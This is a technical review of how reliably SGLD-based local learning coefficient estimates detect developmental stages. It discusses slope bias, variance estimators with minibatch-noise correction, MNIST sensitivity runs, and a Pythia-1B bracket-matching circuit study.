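For the two-layer language model, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the formula gives −4.7‖g‖². A gradient norm of about 0.58 would lower the estimate by 1.57, the full depth of the LM3 dip. If the experiments used half the standard pull, a norm of 0.41 would be enough. The dip depends on how much the slope changes, so a norm that rose from 1 to 1.15 between steps 6,500 and 8,500 would have the same effect.

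Curvature reduces the effect, because the sampler soon reaches the bottom of a valley. In a direction with slope g and curvature h, the slope contributes

−(nβ)² g² (nβh + 2γ) / (2(nβh + γ)²)

When the curvature h is at the cutoff, γ/nβ, the slope's contribution to the estimate is 3/8 of what it would be on a plane. At nine times the cutoff, it is about 5%. In directions that curve downward, the slope contributes more than it would on a plane. The language model's chains of 200 steps are also slightly too short for the sampler to slide its full distance downhill, which reduces the slope's contribution by roughly another 10% in flat directions.

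Nobody seems to have published the gradient norm for this model, so we don't know whether slope explains any of the dip. The loss falls at nearly the same rate per unit of log t before, during and after LM3. This is only weak evidence against a sudden steepening of the landscape, because the speed of learning also depends on the optimizer. Measuring the gradient on a large sample of text at the 20 or so checkpoints in LM3 would take far less compute than estimating the LLC again.

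The original regression model is more sensitive to slope. Its published settings give −67‖g‖² or −667‖g‖², depending on which value of the localization pull is correct. For Carroll and colleagues, who used almost no localization, the formula gives −90,000‖g‖², but their chains would need about 4 million steps to reach that value. Over the steps they kept, a flat direction would contribute about −73g², which is still about 15 times as much as in the language model.

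If the gradient shrinks during training, this bias fades and the estimate rises even if nothing else changes. This would exaggerate the early rises in a curve. The bias would make the estimate fall only if the gradient grew or the curvature that limits its effect shrank.

### Why the estimates may still be usable

Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the estimator works at all when the network is far from a minimum. Chen and Murfet offer a possible explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). They split the statistical patterns in text into components called modes and rank them by strength. They prove that if the network's gradients barely respond to modes below a certain strength, the LLC estimate is insensitive to those modes.

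A checkpoint could therefore be close to a minimum for the strong patterns even though the loss on real text still slopes down because of the faint ones. In this account, raising nβ brings fainter patterns into the estimate. This fits the formula for a plane, where the effect of a small gradient grows with the square of nβ.

The argument is most reassuring after a network has learned the strong patterns. It helps less while the network is still learning one, as in LM3 and LM4, when the language model learns to copy repeated text. The turning points around LM3 are therefore among those where the effect of slope is hardest to dismiss.

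### Replacing the mean with the variance

The standard estimate needs a reference loss to subtract, and away from a minimum it isn't clear which loss that should be. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed an estimator that avoids the choice. (The title uses another name for the learning coefficient.) In the ideal case, the gamma distribution of the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so λ is also

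(nβ)² Var[ℓ(w)]

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so there is nothing to subtract.

Imai proved that this estimator converges to the true coefficient as the number of data points, n, grows. The error shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand data points to a million reduces it by only about 30%. In simulations with a mixture of two normal distributions, where the true coefficient is 0.75, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. The proof applies to the whole posterior distribution of a statistical model and does not cover a short sampling chain around a half-trained network.

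The variance estimate also doesn't remove the effect of slope. On a tilted plane, the loss has variance ‖g‖²/γ, so the estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. A slope that lowers the standard curve would therefore raise the variance curve. But curvature suppresses the effect faster. At the cutoff, slope has only 1/8 of the effect it would have on a plane, compared with 3/8 for the standard estimate.

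### Subtracting the minibatch noise

When researchers measure the loss on minibatches, it varies with how hard the examples are, even if the parameters haven't moved. This noise tends to cancel in an average, which fits the negligible effect of minibatch size in the regression model's checks. But it increases the variance, and the estimator multiplies that increase by (nβ)².

Cai's correction measures the loss several times at the same parameters. At each of M sampled parameter settings, the method draws N fresh minibatches and records the average loss L̄ₘ and the variance sₘ² between the minibatches. The corrected estimate is

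(nβ)² [ S²(L̄) − (1/M) Σ sₘ²/N ]

where S²(L̄) is the sample variance of the M averages. The second term is the part of that variance that comes from the choice of minibatches.

Cai proves that, for any fixed set of sampled parameters, the expected value of this estimate is exactly (nβ)² times the variance of their noiseless losses. This holds even if the chain hasn't converged. But the minibatches used to measure the loss must be independent of each other and of those used to update the sampler, so the losses that Hoogland and colleagues reuse from their gradient steps would not meet this condition. The theorem doesn't establish that the sampled parameters represent the localized distribution, or that the result equals the LLC.

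The correction works well on two artificial losses, u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2. With nβ = 10,000 and noise of standard deviation 0.002, noise should in theory add 6.25 to the uncorrected estimate, even after averaging 64 measurements. The uncorrected estimates were 6.83 and 6.68, and the corrected ones were 0.58 and 0.43. Subtracting the lowest noisy loss from the mean instead gave about 11 for both, because the difference is multiplied by nβ, which turns an error of 0.001 in the reference loss into an error of 10 in the estimate.

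### Five runs on handwritten digits

Cai's digit classifiers are five small networks, each trained for 100 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. The estimates at each saved checkpoint come from five independent chains. The table gives averages over the five networks. The first three columns of estimates use the mean sampled loss and differ only in what they subtract from it.

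| Epoch | Minus checkpoint's loss | Minus lowest loss in chain | Minus lowest loss in final chain | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15,513 | 319 | 7,069 | 5,709 | 4,650 |
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

Whether the mean-based estimate rises or falls again depends on the choice of reference loss. The corrected variance falls to its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks, then rises by 28% to 39% by the end of training. The uncorrected variance, by contrast, keeps falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five.

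Minibatch noise hides the turn. It makes up 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise falls by 290 and the rest of the variance rises by 48, so the total falls by 242.

That share is surprisingly large given that Cai measured the loss on 512 minibatches of 64 images at each parameter setting. The remaining noise in the loss has a standard deviation of only about 0.0025, but its variance is multiplied by (nβ)², which is 100 million. The minibatches total 32,768 images, more than half the training set. With less than twice the computation, Cai could have used all 60,000 images and had no minibatch noise to correct. That would be a good check on the correction, which is more useful for data sets too large to evaluate in full.

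The negative numbers in the first column show how far the sampler can drift to lower loss. The untrained network has a loss of 2.30, but chains that start from it average about 0.75, so the sampler has done much of the training itself. The standard estimate stays negative until epoch 8. Researchers who followed the advice of Hoogland and colleagues would have rejected these settings and strengthened the pull toward the starting point, so estimates that use different reference losses probably disagree more here than they would with a well-tuned sampler.

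### Changing the localization

Cai describes localization by a radius, 1/√γ, instead of by γ. In the main experiment, the radius equals the root-mean-square size of the weights at that checkpoint. Sampling typically moves each weight about one radius from its checkpoint value, so the total displacement is about as large as the weight vector itself, which is a long way for an estimate that is meant to be local.

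To see whether the turn depends on this choice, Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with other radii:

| Radius, relative to main setting | Corrected variance at epoch 40 | At epoch 100 | Networks with a late rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 180 | 228 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 463 | 564 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 840 | 894 | 4 of 5 |

The early fall appears in all 20 combinations of network and radius, and the later rise appears in 19. None of the other studies of LLC curves has tested as directly whether a turn persists when localization changes. But the test covers only three epochs, so it can't show whether the lowest point stays at the same epoch when the radius changes. The rise is also small at the smallest radius and uncertain at the largest, where it averages 53 with a standard deviation of 74 across networks. The uncorrected variance also rises on average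 at the largest radius, so noise doesn't always hide the turn.

The changing radius is a bigger concern. The radius scales with the size of the weights, so γ falls whenever the weights grow, and the sampler's settings change during training. At epoch 40, doubling the radius multiplies the corrected variance by 2.6. At that rate, weight growth of a little under 20% between epochs 40 and 100 would be enough to produce the whole average rise. All four rows of the table share this problem because each radius is a multiple of the same weight size. The public code records the radius at every checkpoint, so rerunning it would show how much the weights grew. A run with a fixed radius would settle whether the changing radius causes the rise.

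### Removing the slope

Cai also tried to estimate how much of the turn comes from slope. For each sampled parameter setting, Cai subtracted the change in loss predicted from the checkpoint's gradient, then computed the corrected variance of what was left. After this, only 3 of the 20 combinations of network and radius still have a late rise. At the main radius, the average change goes from +48 to −65, with a standard deviation of 119 across networks.

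This doesn't prove that slope caused the rise. In a curved direction the sampler slides toward the bottom of the valley, where the slope is much smaller than at the checkpoint. There the remaining slope is

gγ / (nβh + γ)

In a steep direction, subtracting the full g from this leaves a slope of nearly −g, so the subtraction adds a slope that was absent during sampling. Cai likewise found a large covariance between the linear part and the remainder, and treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a measurement of curvature. This evidence is not enough to show that the turn is a change in degeneracy.

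### Sweeps on an artificial loss

The other sensitivity tests use the two-parameter artificial loss u²v². The corrected variance stays near 0.45 for localization radii between 1 and 50. It is less predictable with tighter localization, at 0.34 for a radius of 0.2 and 1.73 for a radius of 0.05. With only two minibatches per parameter setting, it averages 1.83, partly because these tests replace negative estimates with zero. With eight or more, the averages range from 0.37 to 0.52.

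The variance-based estimate is more sensitive than the mean-based one to a step size that is too large. At ten times the chosen step size, the mean-based estimate is 0.52 if it uses the exact reference loss, while the corrected variance-based estimate is 3.07, with a standard deviation of 4.90 across five trials. In a quadratic direction, the extra spread from overshooting enters the variance of the loss twice, so overshooting that inflates the mean-based estimate by 11% inflates the variance-based one by 23%. Replacing the standard estimator with the variance-based one would therefore remove the need to choose a reference loss but make the result depend more on the choice of step size.

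### How far the results reach

The MNIST result comes from a single author, one small architecture and one data set, and it uses a different statistic from the one behind the published stage boundaries. Both the slope effect and the minibatch noise in a variance grow with (nβ)², which is about 200,000 times larger at Cai's nβ of 10,000 than at the language model's 21.7. So the 77.5% and the large negative estimates don't apply to the transformers, although the formula for the slope does.

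The meaning of the turn is also unclear. The corrected variance, averaged over the five networks, stays between 175 and 190 from epoch 32 to epoch 64, so the lowest point is hard to place. The training and test losses fall smoothly throughout, and Cai doesn't connect the turn with any change in what the networks compute. The language model's checkpoints around LM3 would be a better test, because its previous-token heads are known to strengthen there. Researchers could compute the standard estimate, the corrected variance and the gradient norm at each one. If the standard estimate dipped while the corrected variance and the gradient norm both rose, slope would be the likely cause of the dip.

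## Pythia-1B: how far the sampler moves the weights

Formulas based on slope and curvature only describe a sampler that stays close to the checkpoint. In November 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun measured how far the sampler travels in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They also identified a mechanism inside the network without using geometry, so they could compare the estimates with it.

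### A circuit for matching brackets

The task is to complete strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). Whenever a closing bracket comes next, the network has to predict the right kind. Most of the experiments use four kinds of bracket. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero (zero-ablation) and recorded how much the predictions changed. After further tests of what each component reads and writes, they arrived at a circuit of 26 components. Some encode the current bracket, and others track which brackets are open. Later components look up the most recent open bracket and output the matching closing bracket.

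To check this account, they found 24 directions in the network's internal vectors that carry the record of open brackets, and deleted them from the outputs of eight early components. On new strings, accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they deleted random sets of 24 directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is stronger evidence than the rising attention scores in the small language model, because it shows that the network uses the mechanism.

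The circuit has no clear starting point in training, however. Pythia-1B learns the task gradually and still gets 40% of closing brackets wrong at the end, mostly because it predicts another opening bracket instead. On strings with two kinds of bracket, each of three heads in the same layer is also the most useful of the three at some point in the first 5,000 steps. So we can use the circuit to check whether a component's estimate rises and falls with its importance, but not to decide where a stage boundary should be.

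### How far the chains travel

Ji and colleagues count the network's predictions as preserved if the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions (a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are) is at most 0.02 nats. They also require that no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size, measured as the root mean square of its entries.

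They then ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The table gives median distances in units of typical weight size. The last column gives the whole model's loss at closing brackets at the final checkpoint, compared with 1.38 for the undisturbed network.

| Settings | ε | γ | nβ | Distance | Chains that preserve predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
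| Their own sweep | 0.000005 to 0.000025 | 0.012 to 0.1 | 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Reference library | 0.00001 | 100 | 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Reference library | 0.0001 | 100 | 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Reference library | 0.00001 | 100 | 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| Reference library | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| Very strong pull | 0.0000001 | 1,000,000 | not stated | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

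With the settings of the paper's own sweep, which covered every component at every checkpoint, the sampler is nearly a random walk. At each step, the loss gradient was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise. For a single head, the pull would take about three million steps to have much effect, but the chains ran for 160 steps. The loss of 10.56 is close to 10.83, the loss from giving all 50,304 vocabulary tokens equal probability.

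The library's settings give the loss more influence, but the chains still travel several times the typical weight size. Ji and colleagues attribute the distance to noise alone, which isn't quite right for the larger step size. If only noise mattered, a tenfold larger step would multiply the distance by 3.2, but the distance rose by a factor of 2.3. The formula for a flat direction gives the same factor once it includes the pull from γ, so γ limits the movement here, though far too weakly.

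At these settings, the estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. The chain was training the network on the brackets while it sampled, and the average loss fell below the checkpoint's. The choice of loss probably made this easier, because it only counts positions where a closing bracket comes next. A chain can therefore lower it by making opening brackets less likely, without getting better at matching. Hoogland and colleagues measured their networks on the same kind of data as in training, where a chain has less room to improve. The negative estimates are therefore weaker evidence against the published curves than the distances are.

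Limiting the movement to 5% of the typical weight size would require a γ of about 700,000. With γ that large, the loss has almost no influence on the draws, which are just Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues call this distribution the prior. One can still measure total curvature from these draws, but not count directions.

By the quadratic formula, raising nβ along with γ would bring the loss back. Ji and colleagues tried values of nβ up to a million with a different sampler, which can reject a proposed step. At values of 100,000 and above, the chains failed the convergence tests. The steepest directions required such small steps that the sampler explored the other directions very slowly.

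With a low nβ, the sampler is unlikely to leave the network's predictions intact, whatever the value of γ. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so if the loss rises by at most 0.1, the estimate can't exceed nβ/10. For the two-layer language model, which has an nβ of 21.7, that limit is 2.2. Its estimate rises by about 58 over training. If the estimate starts near zero, this corresponds to an average rise in loss of 2.7, so the chains behind LM1 to LM5 also damaged the network's predictions heavily. Nobody seems to have published how far these chains moved the weights relative to the weights' typical size, although this would be easy to calculate from the saved checkpoints.

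### The mirror effect

Once a sampler has destroyed what the network learned, the average sampled loss S is similarly high whichever checkpoint the sampler started from. The estimate, nβ(S − ℓ), then depends mainly on the checkpoint's loss ℓ and rises as ℓ falls, as it roughly did in LR1, LR2 and LM4.

In the sweep of Pythia-1B, the estimate for the whole model correlates at 0.989 with the negative of the loss for two kinds of bracket, and at 0.991 for four. Ji and colleagues also fitted a single constant S to all 154 checkpoints, which explains 86% of the variance in the estimate for two kinds and 92% for four. The fit is worse than the correlations suggest because a correlation allows any slope, while a constant S requires a slope of exactly −nβ. The sampled loss must therefore change somewhat as the checkpoint's loss changes.

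The fit is much worse from step 2,000 onward, where a constant S explains only 18% of the variance for two kinds of bracket and 49% for four. An untrained network does about as badly as uniform guessing, so the large early fall in the loss dominates the correlations over the whole run. After that fall, smaller changes in the sampled loss matter more.

Later in training, the learning-coefficient curve contains information that the loss doesn't, which gives some support to the stage boundaries. But that information may not reflect degeneracy, because growing weights can also lower the estimate.

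The sweep is also an extreme case, because the usual rule, nβ = n/log n, never gives a value below 2.72, and Ji and colleagues used 1.77. The small transformers had values of 21.7 and 66.7, so the loss had more influence on their chains. The correlations of 0.99 show how closely an estimate can track the loss, but the effect could be weaker at other settings.

### Levels and changes

For single components, Ji and colleagues compared the estimates with a feature the network learns during training, the distance back to the most recent open bracket. They fitted a linear readout, called a probe, to measure how well the network's internal vectors encode this distance. With four kinds of bracket, the probe explains 23% of the variance in an untrained network, 64% at step 2,000 and 59% at the end of training.

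Over all of training, the estimate for a typical component has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the probe's score. The correlation is still 0.60 after removing a steady trend over the checkpoints. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next is only 0.05, so we couldn't use a jump in one to predict a jump in the other.

A correlation between the levels of two curves is weak evidence for a stage boundary, because the boundary depends on how the curves change. Two curves can both rise over training and still turn at quite different steps.

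The 0.05 doesn't show that the estimate's timing is wrong, though. Taking differences makes noise more prominent. Suppose two quantities change in perfect step, and their changes between checkpoints have standard deviation s. If each measurement also has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the correlation between the measured changes is

s² / (s² + 2σ²)

With σ three times s, this comes to 0.05. The boundary rule smooths the curve before taking its slope, so measuring changes over five or ten checkpoints would be a fairer test.

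The probe may also be a poor reference for timing. From one checkpoint to the next, the effect of zero-ablating a component has a correlation of 0.00 with the probe, and direct measurements of curvature correlate with it no better. So the SGLD estimate tracks the probe no worse than these measurements, which don't use SGLD.

Weight size explains some of the agreement in level. The correlation is 0.61 after adjusting for the trend and the loss. Also adjusting for each component's weight size lowers it to 0.46, or to 0.24 with two kinds of bracket.

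Ji and colleagues also checked whether it matters which part of a chain they average. Using only the last 60 draws instead of all 160 steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the order of the components (median rank correlation 0.994). This is reassuring for comparing components, although part of the order is easy to get right because a feed-forward block has 16 times as many parameters as a head. To locate a stage boundary, we need the order of the checkpoints for one component, which this correlation doesn't measure. The loss was still rising during the last 60 draws in 90.5% of cases, so a different averaging window could move a turning point if some checkpoints were further from settling than others.

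One change late in training is more encouraging. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowers the network's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect is 1.56 and the individual effects add up to 1.33. The intact network's preference hardly changes between these steps, so the heads have reorganized without a visible change in behavior. Their SGLD estimates are near a low point when the individual effects are small, and rise as those effects grow. The LLC is supposed to reveal this sort of change, but the main comparison uses interventions at only six checkpoints.

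### Draws confined to a region

Since no chain preserved the predictions at ordinary settings, Ji and colleagues built a measurement that doesn't need a chain. They replace the training loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, so no slope biases the result. They then move one component at a time in random directions, discard any draw that changes the predictions too much, and give more weight to the remaining draws with lower divergence.

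For a random displacement of size r, measured in units of typical weight size, the average divergence is approximately

A r² + B r⁴

The coefficient A is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, which contains the curvatures of the divergence. B measures the divergence's first departure from a quadratic. At r = 0.025, nearly every draw preserves the predictions, and the typical error from ignoring B is 0.04%. At r = 0.1, that error is below 1%.

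So within the region where Pythia-1B still makes the same predictions, the estimate reflects almost nothing beyond ordinary curvature. This bears on Hoogland and colleagues' claim that the LLC detects degeneracy that the Hessian misses, which they based on only two summaries of the Hessian. Ji and colleagues used the whole spectrum of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints to calculate the soft count of directions without sampling.

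The SGLD sweep, by contrast, seems to respond mainly to how the loss behaves far from the checkpoint, since its sampler travels several times the weights' typical size. After adjustment for A, the loss, weight size and training step, a component's SGLD estimate has a correlation of 0.50 with B over training. Its correlation with A is −0.07.

The new measurement does follow changes in the circuit. Changes in a component's Fisher trace between checkpoints correlate with changes in the effect of zero-ablating it. The median correlation is 0.51 after adjusting for the loss, weight size and training step, and the correlation is positive for 97% of components. A second set of bracket strings gave nearly the same result for the 33 components that Ji and colleagues remeasured.

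But much of this agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. The correlation between each component's trace and the typical ablation effect across all components was 0.50, almost as high as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26.

The soft count is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure, and at a high nβ it is more specific to each component. Its changes correlate at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the typical one. But for the 26 components in the bracket circuit, the correlation with their own effect is only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. This raises the total curvature but adds no new directions to the count. A mechanism can therefore grow without raising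 an accurate LLC curve.

Even a clear turn in a component's curve can be caused by changes elsewhere in the network. The Fisher trace of most components falls for much of training and rises again late. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighboring checkpoints and measured the trace of each hybrid. They found that changes in earlier layers account for all of the typical late rise. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace.

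### The same network in different units

The turning points depend strongly on the unit of displacement. The main measurement uses the typical weight size at the end of training as the unit for every checkpoint. For seven components, Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement using the typical weight size at the current checkpoint instead. They describe the results as partly different, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 between the two versions of the Fisher trace. They also publish values of both versions for six checkpoints, which show where each version is lowest among those six.

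| Component | Lowest step, fixed units | Lowest step, current units |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, layer 0 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 2 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 11 | 8,000 | 512 |
| Head 0, layer 0 | 8,000 | 512 |
| Head 2, layer 0 | 32,000 | 512 and 2,000 (tied) |
| Head 4, layer 7 | 8,000 | 0, then rises |
| Head 1, layer 14 | 2,000 | 0 and 512 (tied), then rises |

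The low point comes earlier in all seven components, and the early fall disappears in the last two. The network, checkpoints and bracket strings are the same, and there is no Langevin noise or unfinished chain that could explain the difference.

The units matter because the weights grow during training. At the start, the layer 7 head has a trace of 0.045 in fixed units and 0.002 in current units, which implies that its weights were about a fifth of their final size.

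For SGLD, the equivalent choice is whether to keep γ fixed throughout training, as Hoogland and colleagues did, or lower it as the weights grow, as Cai did. Both are reasonable. Fixing γ keeps the absolute change in the weights the same at every checkpoint, while lowering it as they grow keeps the relative change the same.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a turning point can depend on the measurement, but it has limits. The Fisher trace corresponds to an LLC estimate with a very strong pull, and a soft count at a high nβ should be less sensitive to scale. Six checkpoints are also too few to tell exactly how far each low point moves. The full set would show this, and the same comparison on the regression transformer would test the peak at step 40,000.

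The link with the circuit is also narrow, since it comes from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, components' estimates within the region have a rank correlation of 0.64 with their ablation effects on bracket strings. The correlation falls to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, though they had only 177 closing brackets to test.

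### Other large models

Other researchers have had more encouraging results at this scale with different settings. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For Pythia-1B, its adaptive sampler used a γ of 300, an nβ of 30 and four chains of 100 steps. Ji and colleagues didn't test this combination, so the distances they measured don't apply to it.

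But the estimates are in the hundreds. With an nβ of 30, an estimate of 100 means the average loss rose by 3.3 nats, more than thirty times the limit Ji and colleagues set for counting predictions as preserved. A better sampler may well have reduced the numerical errors, but it still moved the weights far enough to damage the models' predictions.

The same study includes an independent check on the LLC estimates. Rounding a network's weights to fewer distinct values compresses it but raises the loss. For checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, the researchers found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 and compared it with the LLC estimate. The relation was nearly linear over selected ranges of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98.

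This is good evidence that the estimate tracks something about the network, but only in its overall level. Both quantities rise during training, and the researchers point out that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. They don't report how well the checkpoint's loss predicts compressibility, which would be a simple test of whether the match is another mirror effect.

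For models with 160 million parameters or more, the estimate rises smoothly over these checkpoints, so any boundary would depend on the tolerance. The researchers keep the settings fixed for each model because they explicitly hypothesize that the effect of nβ does not distort comparisons between training steps, and stage boundaries depend on that hypothesis too.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used SGLD draws in a way that doesn't depend on an LLC curve. They sampled around a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers, which had learned to prefer long and heavily formatted ones. For each training example, they calculated how its loss and the loss on a benchmark varied together across the draws. They then reweighted the examples and retrained the model.

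Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five training seeds, on questions where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by about as much on questions where style favors the right answer, so overall accuracy barely changed. The draws therefore contained enough information to shift the model's behavior in the intended direction. The mirror effect can't explain this success, because the method uses covariances at a single checkpoint, and subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change them. For the same reason, the result doesn't test whether the estimates turn at the right training step.

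Checkpoint spacing also makes it hard to find stages in models of this size. After step 512, Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, which is too far apart to show a dip as short as LM3. The estimates are also slow to compute. For the largest model in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a single estimate took about 3.5 hours on one high-end GPU, so one curve through all 154 checkpoints would take about 22 days.
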